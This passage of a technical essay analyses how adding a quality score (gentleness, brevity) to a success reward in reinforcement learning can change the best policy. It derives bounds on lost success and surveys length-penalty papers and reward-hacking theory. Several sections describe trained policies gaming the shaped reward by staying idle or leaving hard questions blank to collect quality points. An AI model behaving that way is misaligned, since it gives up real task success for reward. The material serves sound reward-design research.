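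The rule also fails whenever a score has no firm limit. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common length penalty under which a correct answer scores $1 - \gamma \times \text{length}$ and a wrong answer scores 0. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, which is worse than a wrong answer. A small $\gamma$ prevents this only if it is less than 1 divided by the maximum permitted length in tokens.

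Bonuses given at every step can add up to more than the margin. If a robot arm earns up to 0.01 for each smooth movement, it can collect 3 points in a 300-step attempt, three times the value of success. To prevent this, the designer can either average the bonus over the attempt or multiply its width by the maximum number of steps before applying the rule.

A language model judge can put a failure above a success by returning a score outside the requested range. If the prompt asks for a score between 0 and 1 and the judge returns "8", a weight of 0.2 turns this into 1.6 points. Clipping the score to 1 restores success dominance, but it also gives an output full marks for quality because the judge's reply was malformed. It's probably better to discard the reply and query the judge again.

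*ERR+* (2026) limits the score inside the formula. It measures how many standard deviations each answer's length is from its group's average, then applies tanh to keep the result strictly between −1 and 1. A correct answer can gain or lose up to $\alpha$, while a wrong answer can only lose. If $R_b$ and $R_f$ are the base rewards for right and wrong answers, the worst success stays above $R_b - \alpha$ and the best failure gets $R_f$, so success dominance requires only $\alpha \le R_b - R_f$. If short wrong answers could also earn the bonus, $\alpha$ could be only half as large.

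### From the best attempt to the best policy

Success dominance guarantees one-way preservation when nothing in the task happens by chance, meaning that the same actions from the same starting scene always produce the same attempt and the checker always gives that attempt the same verdict. The guarantee also assumes that each scene has a highest-scoring attempt and that the policy is unrestricted, so it can choose any actions in one scene without affecting what it does in another.

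In a given scene, a policy then assigns a probability to each available attempt, and its expected reward is the weighted average of their scores. This average reaches its maximum only if the policy always makes a top-scoring attempt. If any attempt in that scene can succeed, success dominance means the top-scoring attempts are all successes. An optimal policy for $R$ therefore succeeds in every scene where success is possible. No policy can have a higher success rate, so this one is task-optimal.

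A policy that maximizes $J$ may not maximize the shaped reward. For example, a policy that always places the can but clips the pot maximizes $J$, but earns less shaped reward than one that also avoids the pot. In scenes where success is impossible, the tidiest failure earns the most shaped reward, and choosing it does not lower $J$.

Language models fit these assumptions better than robots do. Adding a word to a text has only one possible result, and a program that compares the final answer with a known solution always produces the same result for the same answer. The only randomness is in the model's choice of words, which the policy controls. A robot's grip may slip, however, and the proof fails when success depends on chance, as it did for the bold and careful ways of moving the can. Even a simulator with no randomness can cause the same problem if two scenes look identical to the camera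 but require different movements. The policy has to act the same way in both, so the result is random given what the camera shows.

Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021) proved a related theorem in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*. They call two rewards total-order equivalent if both rank every pair of trajectories the same way, including ties. In a deterministic environment, two such rewards have the same optimal policies because the best trajectories from each state are the same under both.

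Their method, SORS, uses this to speed up learning. It alternates between training the policy and fitting a new reward that gives feedback at every step. The new reward is fitted to rank pairs of past attempts as the original reward does. On several simulated walking and running tasks, SORS learned faster than a standard algorithm using the original reward, and it sometimes matched training on a reward experts had designed by hand.

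The theorem doesn't apply to $R = y + \lambda q$ because $R$ and $y$ aren't total-order equivalent. Two successes tie under $y$, but a gentle one scores higher than a rough one under $R$. $R$ does preserve every strict preference in $y$, which is the only property the proof of one-way preservation uses. SORS probably doesn't meet the condition of its own theorem either, since a neural network will almost never give two successes exactly the same total.

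### Preserving the best policy without success dominance

The deterministic proof requires only that the highest-scoring attempt in each solvable scene be a success. This condition is weaker than success dominance because it allows a poor success to score below a good failure.

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, designed a reward of this kind. It compares each step with earlier attempts at the task. Let $w_h^+(s,a)$ be the share of past successes that took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and let $w_h^-(s,a)$ be the same share for past failures. The reward at that step is

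$$r_h(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w_h^+(s,a)}{w_h^-(s,a)}\right),$$

where $r^{\text{out}}$ is 1 on reaching success and 0 otherwise, and the clip function limits the logarithm to between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. Steps typical of past successes earn a bonus and steps typical of past failures a penalty. A step that no past success contains gets the lowest value, $-\lambda\beta$, even if no failure contains it either.

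Tsao and colleagues proved that, if the environment's transitions are deterministic, every policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the success rate. This holds for any positive $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and any collection of past attempts. The proof sorts states into live ones, from which success is still possible in the remaining time, and dead ones, from which it isn't. No past success can have passed through a dead state, so an attempt in a dead state with $k$ steps left earns exactly $-\lambda\beta k$ from then on. An attempt that goes on to succeed from a live state earns at least $-\lambda\beta$ per step plus 1 point for succeeding, so it earns at least $1 - \lambda\beta k$. By induction backwards from the final step, an optimal policy never moves from a live state to a dead one, so it succeeds whenever success is possible.

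Tsao and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\beta = 20$ in their main simulations, so a single step can gain or lose as much as a success is worth. In a ten-step attempt, the arm might follow a familiar route for seven steps at +1 each, then make a mistake and lose 1 point on each of the last three, for a total of 4. Another attempt might succeed on its last step by a route that no past success has used, for a total of $-10 + 1 = -9$, which is 13 points lower than the failure. But in the first attempt, the arm could have continued from its seventh step to a success, for a total of at least $7 - 3 + 1 = 5$, so failing is still not optimal.

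Here too, a policy that is best under the combined reward is also best under the outcome reward, but the reverse may not be true, because the outcome reward gives familiar and unfamiliar successes the same value. The theorem also assumes that a past success can be repeated, which chance can prevent.

The experiments tested the method well outside the settings the theorem covers. Camera images never repeat exactly, which makes counts useless, so Tsao and colleagues instead trained a classifier to distinguish steps in successes from steps in failures. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the final success rates averaged more than 80%. On three other simulated tasks, the policy reached about 90% success, while the competing methods didn't improve at all. A pretrained robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters reached 90% success in about half as many training steps as it needed with the outcome reward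 alone. With the method, a physical arm also exceeded 80% success on three tasks, even though real objects don't behave deterministically.

The bonus is a good way to speed up learning, but it doesn't measure quality. If past successes on Move Can Pot included shoving the pot against the can, the bonus would encourage more shoving.

### Scoring successes, failures or both

A quality score can apply to all attempts, only to successes, or only to failures. The three basic forms compare as follows for $q$ between 0 and 1.

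| Form | Failures | Successes | Weight needed for success dominance | Same-outcome groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: $y + \lambda q$ | 0 to $\lambda$ | 1 to $1+\lambda$ | $0 < \lambda < 1$ | All-fail and all-success |
| Success-only: $y(1 + \lambda q)$ | 0 | 1 to $1+\lambda$ | Any $\lambda > 0$ | All-success |
| Failure-only: $y + \lambda(1-y)q$ | 0 to $\lambda$ | 1 | $0 < \lambda < 1$ | All-fail |

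The additive form provides a signal in the most groups, but it also rewards failures in which the arm never attempts the task. An arm that never moves touches nothing, so it earns $q = 1$ and a reward of 0.2. An arm that reaches for the can, grazes the pot and drops the can earns less. If successes are very rare at the start, training could teach the arm to stay still. Deng and colleagues make this less likely by starting with policies that have learned from demonstrations and sometimes succeed. A designer training a policy from scratch could require some progress before counting the score, for example by setting $q$ to zero unless the arm has lifted the can.

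The success-only form avoids the problem because an idle arm gets no reward. It also keeps every success above every failure, however large the weight, although a large weight can still favor a policy that succeeds less often when chance is involved. However, a group of eight failures still provides no training signal, and such groups slow down early robot training.

The failure-only form is the right choice for a designer who wants faster learning but doesn't care how the task gets done. All successes score 1, so if success is possible in every scene, the deterministic argument shows that exactly the same policies are best under both rewards. If some scenes are unsolvable, the score breaks ties between failures in those scenes, and preservation is again one-way, meaning that any policy that is best under the new reward is also best under the original, but the reverse may not hold.

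Successes and failures can also be scored differently. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) describes T2T, which rewards shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones, on the theory that a model that fails should explore more. During training, correct answers did get shorter and wrong ones longer. The increase in wrong answers' length may partly be a selection effect, because the problems the model still fails late in training tend to be harder, and harder problems get longer answers anyway.

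### Length penalties for correct answers

Brevity is the most common quality score for language models. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, apply it only to correct answers:

$$R = y\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad z = \frac{\text{length} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same question, so answers to hard questions aren't penalized for being longer than answers to easy ones. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct answer of average length scores 0.9, and one that is a standard deviation longer scores about 0.85. A correct answer of any length scores more than $1 - \alpha$, while a wrong answer scores 0.

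This is the success-only form with a different scale. If $q = 1 - \sigma(z)$, then

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z) = (1-\alpha)\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,q\right),$$

so $\alpha = 0.2$ corresponds to $\lambda = 0.25$. Multiplying every reward by the same constant, $1 - \alpha$, doesn't affect which policy is best.

Arora and Zanette prove that the policy that maximizes this reward has perfect accuracy if the model can represent any probability distribution over a finite list of answers, separately for each question, and every question has a correct answer on the list. These are the deterministic proof's assumptions, strengthened to require that every question be solvable. The printed formula for the maximizing policy omits the factor $y$, apparently by mistake. Without that factor, the best policy would always give the shortest answer, right or wrong.

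The proof also treats the length penalty as a fixed function, but the mean in the formula falls as the model's answers get shorter. An answer that was shorter than average early in training can be longer than average later, so the penalty keeps favoring shorter answers throughout training.

Real models come close to the guarantee but don't meet it. Arora and Zanette trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for 100 reinforcement learning steps. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the larger model's answers on MATH500, a set of competition problems, shortened from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy dropped by 1%. With $\alpha = 0.2$ on AIME 2024, a much harder contest, the length fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and accuracy by 2%. The largest weight, 0.4, reduced accuracy more, and Arora and Zanette suspect this happened because the answers shortened too quickly for the model to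 adapt.

Answers to both sets of problems also got shorter when $\alpha$ was zero, so the penalty caused only part of the saving. Compared with the run with $\alpha = 0$, the run with $\alpha = 0.2$ used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K, whose school-level problems need less reasoning, but only 22% fewer on AIME.

A success-only score can also reward the method of reasoning. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, compare each correct answer with an expert's solution to the same problem. They calculate how each text would change the model if it trained on it, using only the model's output layer, and measure how closely the two directions match. The reward is

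$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,\max(0, \hat b) + p & \text{if correct,} \\ p & \text{if wrong,} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat b$ is the match minus the average match among correct answers in the group, and $p \le 0$ is a penalty for bad formatting. The bonus can't lower a correct answer's reward, and a wrong answer never gets it.

Zheng and colleagues state a theorem that correct answers always score higher than wrong ones, but their comparison leaves out the correct answer's format penalty. A badly formatted correct answer with no bonus scores $1 + p$, where $p$ is the negative format penalty, and a well-formatted wrong answer scores 0. The penalty must therefore be smaller than 1 point for every correct answer to score above every wrong one. They describe it as small, so their reward probably meets this condition.

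Adding the bonus reportedly produced statistically significant gains on contest mathematics over the same algorithms without it, across ten runs, for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. However, the score measures similarity to an expert's solution rather than quality in general. On six problems with several correct methods, answers that used the expert's method had an average match of 0.45, against 0.13 for the others. A shorter or more elegant solution might therefore earn no bonus because it differed from the expert's.

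### When length penalties reduce accuracy

Success dominance concerns the ranking of finished attempts, and training can still go badly wrong while it holds. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared length penalties on a model with 1.7 billion parameters over 1,200 training steps. One of the rewards was $y - 0.3\,\ell/L$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ the limit. A correct answer scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one less than 0, yet accuracy on MATH500 fell from 88.8% before training to 68.0%, and answers shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561. (A separate format score, worth as much as a correct answer, complicates the comparison, but Lee and colleagues included it in their other rewards too.)

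A brief test of a penalty can be misleading. At step 400, the same run still looked successful, with an accuracy of 86.8% and answers of 3,279 tokens.

Training collapsed in all eight runs where a wrong answer's reward varied continuously with its length. Even a weight of 0.01 on wrong answers was enough. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the way GRPO rescales rewards within each group. But their general formula penalizes short wrong answers, while their explanation depends on a penalty for long ones, so it isn't clear how much of the explanation applies to each run.

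Limiting the score to correct answers helped but didn't solve the problem. With the reward $y + 0.3\,y\,(1 - \ell/L)$, one run finished at 84.4% accuracy with 2,255 tokens per answer. A second run, identical except for its random seed, finished at 59.6% with 591 tokens. Two seeds on one small model are too few to tell how often this happens, but they show that a single good run is weak evidence that the reward is safe.

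ACOER, from Lee and colleagues, also scores only correct answers, but it adjusts the weight during training. The weight starts at 0.02, grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% at a time if accuracy drops by more than two percentage points. ACOER kept average accuracy at 88.4% while cutting length by 62%, but accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

Other methods reduce the pressure to shorten answers when accuracy is at risk. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes Light-R1, which limits the reward for shortening correct answers to prevent an early collapse in length, and a method by Su and Cardie that adjusts the penalty as accuracy changes. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* replaces the gradual penalty with a step function based on a target length. In Lee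 and colleagues' comparison, penalties with a simple threshold didn't lead to collapse.

A threshold can still penalize good answers, as *Think Twice* (2026) shows for a success-only reward. Correct answers no longer than the median correct answer in their group get 1, longer correct answers get 0.5, and wrong answers get 0. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is correct and half of those are short, the group's average is $0.75p$. Once $p$ exceeds two thirds, the average is above 0.5, so every long correct answer has a negative advantage and training makes it less likely. The proposed fix sets a correct answer's advantage to zero whenever it would be negative. The model in which the problem was found was not retrained with the fix.

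The evidence on penalizing wrong answers is mixed. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports an experiment that applied a length penalty of up to 0.5 to the reward for every answer, right or wrong. A model with 7 billion parameters became more accurate and more concise on yes-or-no questions about stories. The penalty may be safer there because the task needs less reasoning than contest mathematics. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every reasoning step badly reduced accuracy on hard problems such as those in AIME.

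*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that the form of the length penalty matters less than the training algorithm. It uses the simplest penalty, which cuts off answers at a fixed length and gives unfinished ones no reward. After several changes to the optimization, answers became over 70% shorter and accuracy exceeded that of all earlier methods it compared. The cutoff redefines success as "correct within the limit", so there is no separate quality score to weigh against success. A problem that needs a longer answer can't earn a reward during training, and no condition on $\lambda$ can protect the model's ability to solve it.

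## Choosing the weight when success is uncertain

A weight below 1 gives every success a higher reward than every failure, but when outcomes involve chance, keeping the task-optimal policy best usually requires a much smaller weight.

Suppose the arm has two methods for Move Can Pot. Method A succeeds 90% of the time with a mean quality of 0.2, and method B succeeds 85% of the time with a mean quality of 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.2$, their expected shaped rewards are

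$$A:\; 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.94, \qquad B:\; 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 1.03.$$

B scores higher, so training gives up five percentage points of success. A stays best only if $0.90 + 0.2\lambda > 0.85 + 0.9\lambda$, which means

$$\lambda < \frac{0.05}{0.7} \approx 0.071.$$

The weight sets an exchange rate between success and quality. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a policy that succeeds one percentage point less often still earns a higher reward if its mean quality is more than 0.05 higher. A developer who handles fragile goods might accept that rate and prefer B. The danger is that a developer chooses 0.2 because it looks safely below 1, without realizing that it sets this rate.

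Limiting the score to successes doesn't remove the problem. If quality is unrelated to success within each method, the reward $y(1+\lambda q)$ gives A an average of $0.90 \times 1.04 = 0.936$ and B an average of $0.85 \times 1.18 = 1.003$.

### Three bounds on the loss

A designer rarely knows the success rate and quality of every available policy, but can calculate three bounds on the loss with less information. All three are derived here from the definitions of $J$, $Q$ and $\lambda$, not taken from a paper.

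The absolute bound applies to the additive reward $y + \lambda q$. Let $\pi^*$ be a task-optimal policy with success rate $J^*$, and let $\pi_R$ be a policy that maximizes the additive reward. Since $\pi_R$ scores at least as high as $\pi^*$,

$$J(\pi_R) + \lambda Q(\pi_R) \ge J^* + \lambda Q(\pi^*),$$

and therefore

$$J^* - J(\pi_R) \le \lambda\,\big[Q(\pi_R) - Q(\pi^*)\big] \le \lambda.$$

Maximizing the additive reward lowers the success rate by at most $\lambda$ from the best achievable, $J^*$. A weight of 0.2 can reduce it by up to 20 percentage points, and a developer who will accept a loss of one point can use 0.01. The bound holds however random the task is, and for any restricted set of policies, as long as $J^*$ means the best success rate within that set. If training stops at a policy whose additive reward is $\varepsilon$ below the maximum, the bound becomes $\lambda + \varepsilon$.

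The gap bound gives a condition for losing nothing. It assumes a finite problem, with finitely many states and actions and a limit on the number of steps. The state must also record whatever the score depends on, such as the hardest knock so far. There are then finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same state. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between $J^*$ and the highest success rate of any deterministic policy that isn't task-optimal. If $\lambda < \Delta$, every such policy has a shaped reward of at most

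$$(J^* - \Delta) + \lambda < J^*,$$

while a task-optimal policy gets at least $J^*$.

This also holds for policies that randomize. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that fixed weights turn several rewards into one ordinary reward, for which some deterministic policy is always optimal. A randomizing policy's success rate and quality are weighted averages of those of deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the corresponding fact for long-run average costs. A weighted average reaches the maximum only if every policy included in it does, so every policy that is optimal for the shaped reward is task-optimal, which is one-way preservation.

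In the example the gap is 0.05, so any weight below 0.05 is safe. The exact limit is higher, at 0.071, because the two methods differ in quality by 0.7 rather than a full point.

If the policy can treat each starting scene separately, the designer can apply the gap bound to each scene and keep $\lambda$ below the smallest gap. This is much less strict than using the overall gap, because in a scene that comes up once in a thousand attempts, a choice that halves the chance of success barely changes $J$ but also barely changes $Q$. When nothing happens by chance, every deterministic policy either succeeds or fails in a given scene, so the gap in a solvable scene is 1 and the condition becomes $\lambda < 1$, as in the deterministic proof.

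Some problems have no gap. Suppose the arm can set its carefulness $c$ anywhere between 0 and 1, with success rate $0.9 - 0.5c^2$ and mean quality $c$. The shaped reward is highest at $c = \lambda$, so every positive weight lowers the success rate, by $\lambda^2/2$. One-way preservation therefore fails for every positive weight, but a small weight does almost no harm. The success rate falls by two percentage points at $\lambda = 0.2$ and by only about a tenth of a point at $\lambda = 0.05$.

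The relative bound applies to the success-only reward $y(1+\lambda q)$. Its expected value $V$ lies between $J$ and $(1+\lambda)J$, because $q$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\pi_S$ maximizes $V$, then

$$(1+\lambda)\,J(\pi_S) \ge V(\pi_S) \ge V(\pi^*) \ge J^*, \qquad\text{so}\qquad J(\pi_S) \ge \frac{J^*}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the policy's success rate is at least 83% of the best possible rate. With $\lambda = 1$, it could fall to half of the best possible rate, even though every success still scores above every failure.

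The same argument shows that, under any reward that gives 0 for a failure and between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ for a success, the policy keeps at least the fraction $s_{\min}/s_{\max}$ of $J^*$. This helps explain why *GRPO-LEAD* (2025), a method for concise mathematical reasoning, gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0. It multiplies a correct answer's reward by a factor that falls with length, and the larger penalty for failure has the same effect as a smaller weight on length. Suppose the length factor ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. If wrong answers scored 0, the guaranteed fraction would be $0.8/1.2$, or 67%. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change how policies compare, so the −1 version is equivalent to scoring wrong answers 0 and correct ones 1.8 to 2.2, which guarantees $1.8/2.2$, or 82%.

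### When staying still pays

The difference between an absolute and a relative loss matters most on hard tasks. Suppose the best policy succeeds 5% of the time, so $J^* = 0.05$, and its failed attempts have a mean quality of 0.4. An idle arm has quality $q = 1$.

| Reward with $\lambda = 0.2$ | Arm that tries | Arm that stays still |
|---|---|---|
| Additive: $y + \lambda q$ | $0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13$ | $0.20$ |
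| Success-only: $y(1+\lambda q)$ | between $0.05$ and $0.06$ | $0$ |

Under the additive reward, the arm scores highest by not trying. The absolute bound doesn't rule this out, because it allows the success rate to fall by 0.2 and the best achievable rate is only 0.05. Trying would score higher only with a weight below $0.05/0.6 \approx 0.083$. Under the success-only reward, an idle arm scores zero, and the relative bound guarantees a success rate of at least $0.05/1.2$, or about 4.2%.

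A high average success rate can hide this problem. Suppose the arm succeeds 95% of the time in nine tenths of the scenes and 5% of the time in the rest, for an average of 86%. If the policy can recognize the hard scenes, it learns from the additive reward to stay still in them. The average falls only to 85.5%, which a developer could mistake for noise. But the robot has stopped attempting a tenth of its scenes, so it no longer gets the occasional successes it could learn from. A language model with a brevity score can similarly learn to leave hard questions blank.

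### What happens at larger weights

These bounds describe the worst case, and real tasks can allow a much wider range of weights. Deng and colleagues varied the weight on two robot tasks and measured how many fewer simulated attempts training needed to match the result of success-only training.

| Weight | Lift Pot | Move Can Pot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 41% |
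| 1 | 25% | 3% |
| 2 | 53% | never matched it |

At a weight of 0.9, the absolute bound would allow a loss of 90 points, but training worked well on both tasks, probably because gentle attempts also succeed more often on them. The policy can therefore be gentle without giving up much success. The savings dropped at a weight of 1, where the best failure can tie with the worst success. Deng and colleagues treat the good result for Lift Pot at a weight of 2 as an outlier.

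The comparison may favor the larger weights, though, because its target was "calibrated success", which discounts each success according to the number of unwanted contacts. A policy that succeeded slightly less often but with fewer unwanted contacts could still match it.

Deng and colleagues also replaced the quality score with a random number. A random score has the same mean under every policy, so it can't change which policy is best at any weight. But training with the random score never matched success-only training on Lift Pot, and on Move Can Pot it matched it only at weights of 0.2 and 0.5. A large weight on a noisy score can therefore harm training even when it doesn't change which policy is best.

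### One style for every prompt

A model that can't adapt to each prompt faces the same trade-off that chance creates, even if every outcome is certain.

Suppose a language model must answer every prompt in either a short style or a long one. Both styles solve the easy prompts, which make up nine tenths of the total, but only the long style solves the rest. Short answers have a brevity score of 0.9 and long ones 0.2.

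| Policy | Success rate | Mean quality | $y + 0.2q$ | $y(1+0.2q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.040 | 1.040 |
| Always short | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.080 | 1.062 |
| Short if easy, long if hard | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.166 | 1.166 |

A model that can tell the prompts apart gets everything right and scores highest, but one limited to a single style does best by always answering briefly, which fails every hard prompt. With the additive reward, the long style scores higher than the brief one only if $\lambda < 0.1/0.7 \approx 0.143$. The next prompt is a random draw for the model, so committing to a style is like choosing between methods A and B.

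Real models fall in between, since the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts. Training that shortens answers to easy prompts can also shorten answers to hard ones. This may explain a result in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where a fixed penalty on every step did the most damage on contest problems.

Adjusting the penalty prompt by prompt works only if the model can learn to answer hard and easy prompts differently. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) makes this kind of adjustment by applying a length penalty only when enough of the answers to a prompt are correct. If the model has only one style, switching the penalty off for hard prompts isn't enough. With no brevity score on the hard prompts and the success-only reward on the easy ones, the long style averages $0.9 \times 1.04 + 0.1 = 1.036$, while the short style still averages 1.062.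 In that case, the overall weight has to come down.

The absolute and relative bounds still hold for such a model, because they compare only policies the model can represent. The gap bound may not hold, because it requires that the model can represent the relevant deterministic policies.

### Training with a penalty for drifting

Many methods for language models don't maximize the reward alone. They also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The objective is

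$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Take a single prompt with deterministic dynamics, so that the policy alone decides the probability of each complete answer $\tau$. If $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$ over all answers, the objective equals

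$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}\right).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when the two distributions are the same. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$. It keeps some probability on every answer the reference model might give, including wrong ones.

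Let $p_0$ be the reference model's success rate and $p$ the optimal policy's. Adding up the probability of all successes and dividing by that of all failures gives the odds of success:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{1/\beta}\; \frac{M_1}{M_0}, \qquad M_k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\lambda q/\beta} \,\big|\, y = k\big].$$

The outcome reward alone multiplies the reference model's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. The quality score multiplies them again by $M_1/M_0$, which is above 1 if the model's successes tend to have higher quality than its failures, and below 1 if they tend to have lower quality.

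Here, any positive weight on the quality score changes the optimal policy whenever two possible answers to a prompt differ in quality, because each answer's probability depends on its reward. An undiscounted potential-based bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt, and that amount cancels when the probabilities are normalized by $Z$.

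A weaker guarantee does hold. In the worst case, all successes have $q = 0$ and all failures have $q = 1$. Then $M_1/M_0 = e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, and the reference odds are multiplied by

$$e^{(1-\lambda)/\beta}.$$

This is above 1 whenever $\lambda < 1$, so for a single prompt on which the reference policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, the additive score leaves the success rate above the reference policy's. The rate may still end up below what training on the outcome reward alone would reach. With $p_0 = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, outcome-only training reaches 45%. The additive score can lower that to 35% if failures are cleaner, or raise it to 55% if successes are cleaner.

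The success-only score does better here. It leaves the failures' share unchanged, so $M_0$ becomes 1, while $M_1$ is at least 1. On a single prompt with deterministic dynamics, it never lowers the success rate below what outcome-only training reaches with the same $\beta$.

Both guarantees extend to many prompts if the model can treat each one separately, but they no longer hold when success depends partly on chance. Suppose the reference policy picks methods A and B equally often and succeeds 87.5% of the time, and let $\beta = 0.1$. Training can change how often the policy picks each method but not how an attempt turns out, so each method's share depends on its expected reward. Training on the outcome reward alone raises A's share to 62% and the success rate to 88.1%. Adding the quality score with $\lambda = 0.2$ instead lowers A's share to 29% and the success rate to 86.4%, below the 87.5%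 before training.

### Why some rankings must change

A weight that preserves the best policy doesn't preserve the ranking of all policies. Suppose a rough policy and a gentle policy both succeed 90% of the time, with mean qualities of 0.2 and 0.9. Now suppose the gentle policy is changed so that it fails violently, with $q = 0$, in 0.5% of its attempts. Its success rate and mean quality both drop to 0.8955. With a weight of only 0.01, the rough policy scores 0.902 and the gentle one about 0.904, so the policy that succeeds less often ranks higher. A smaller weight reduces how much success the gentle policy can lose and still rank higher, but no positive weight reduces that amount to zero.

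Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that this is almost unavoidable. They call two rewards hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another under one reward but strictly lower under the other, and unhackable otherwise. This definition allows one reward to break the other's ties, which is what a quality score should do.

Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies includes every small change to the action probabilities of at least one policy in it, two rewards can be unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. Two different linear functions slope in different directions, so near any policy there is a small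 step that raises one and lowers the other. The theorem also applies to nearly deterministic policies and to the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best, so considering only good policies doesn't help.

For any finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that if at least two policies have different visit frequencies, every reward has a non-trivial unhackable partner that doesn't rank the list identically. The additive reward is unhackable on such a list if $\lambda$ is smaller than the smallest non-zero difference in $J$ between two of its policies. A developer choosing among ten saved versions of a policy could use such a weight, but it's simpler to compare their success rates directly and use quality to break ties.

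*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the list to the optimized policy and the reference policy, and proves that its repaired reward is unhackable for these two. The single-prompt result for KL-regularised training gives the same kind of guarantee. When $\lambda < 1$, the trained policy beats the reference on both shaped reward and success, but the result does not cover the policies in between.

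Training won't necessarily find a reversed pair of policies, even if one exists. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, since it counts tiny reversals and policies that no training run would reach. For a quality score, the absolute bound is more informative. If one policy has a higher additive reward than another, its success rate can be lower by at most $\lambda$.

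### Alternatives to a fixed weight

A developer who wants quality only to break ties can rank policies by $J$, then by $Q$ when success rates are equal. This is called a lexicographic objective. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that no single reward for states and actions can reproduce this ranking of all policies, except in degenerate cases such as when both scores already rank the policies identically. Preserving only the best policy is easier, because with a weight below the gap, the policy that maximizes $J + \lambda Q$ is task-optimal and has the highest quality among task-optimal policies, so it is also best under the lexicographic objective.

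The gap is usually unknown. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) designed algorithms that pursue the two objectives separately, but these have a similar problem. One method keeps every action whose estimated task value is within a tolerance of the best, then picks the one with the highest secondary value. The tolerance has to be positive because the estimates contain errors, but convergence to the lexicographic optimum requires it to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between two actions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is generally impossible to know in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove that the eventual loss on the first objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is the tolerance and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.001 allows a loss of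 up to 0.1.

Strict priority can also have odd results when an agent can't learn the first objective. In one experiment by Skalse and colleagues, cars crossing a busy intersection had to avoid collisions first and reach their destination second. No algorithm learned to avoid collisions better than a random driver, but the lexicographic ones still got better at reaching the destination. They call this failing gracefully. If success comes first and the contact score second, an arm that can't yet do a task might learn to stay still.

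Other versions apply the priority only until the first objective reaches a threshold. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report that earlier methods for such tasks lacked guarantees and sometimes never reached the goal.

The developer may also not want strict priority, since it would reject any improvement in gentleness, however large, that caused one more failure in a million attempts. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) say in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that such preferences suit only objectives that can't be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

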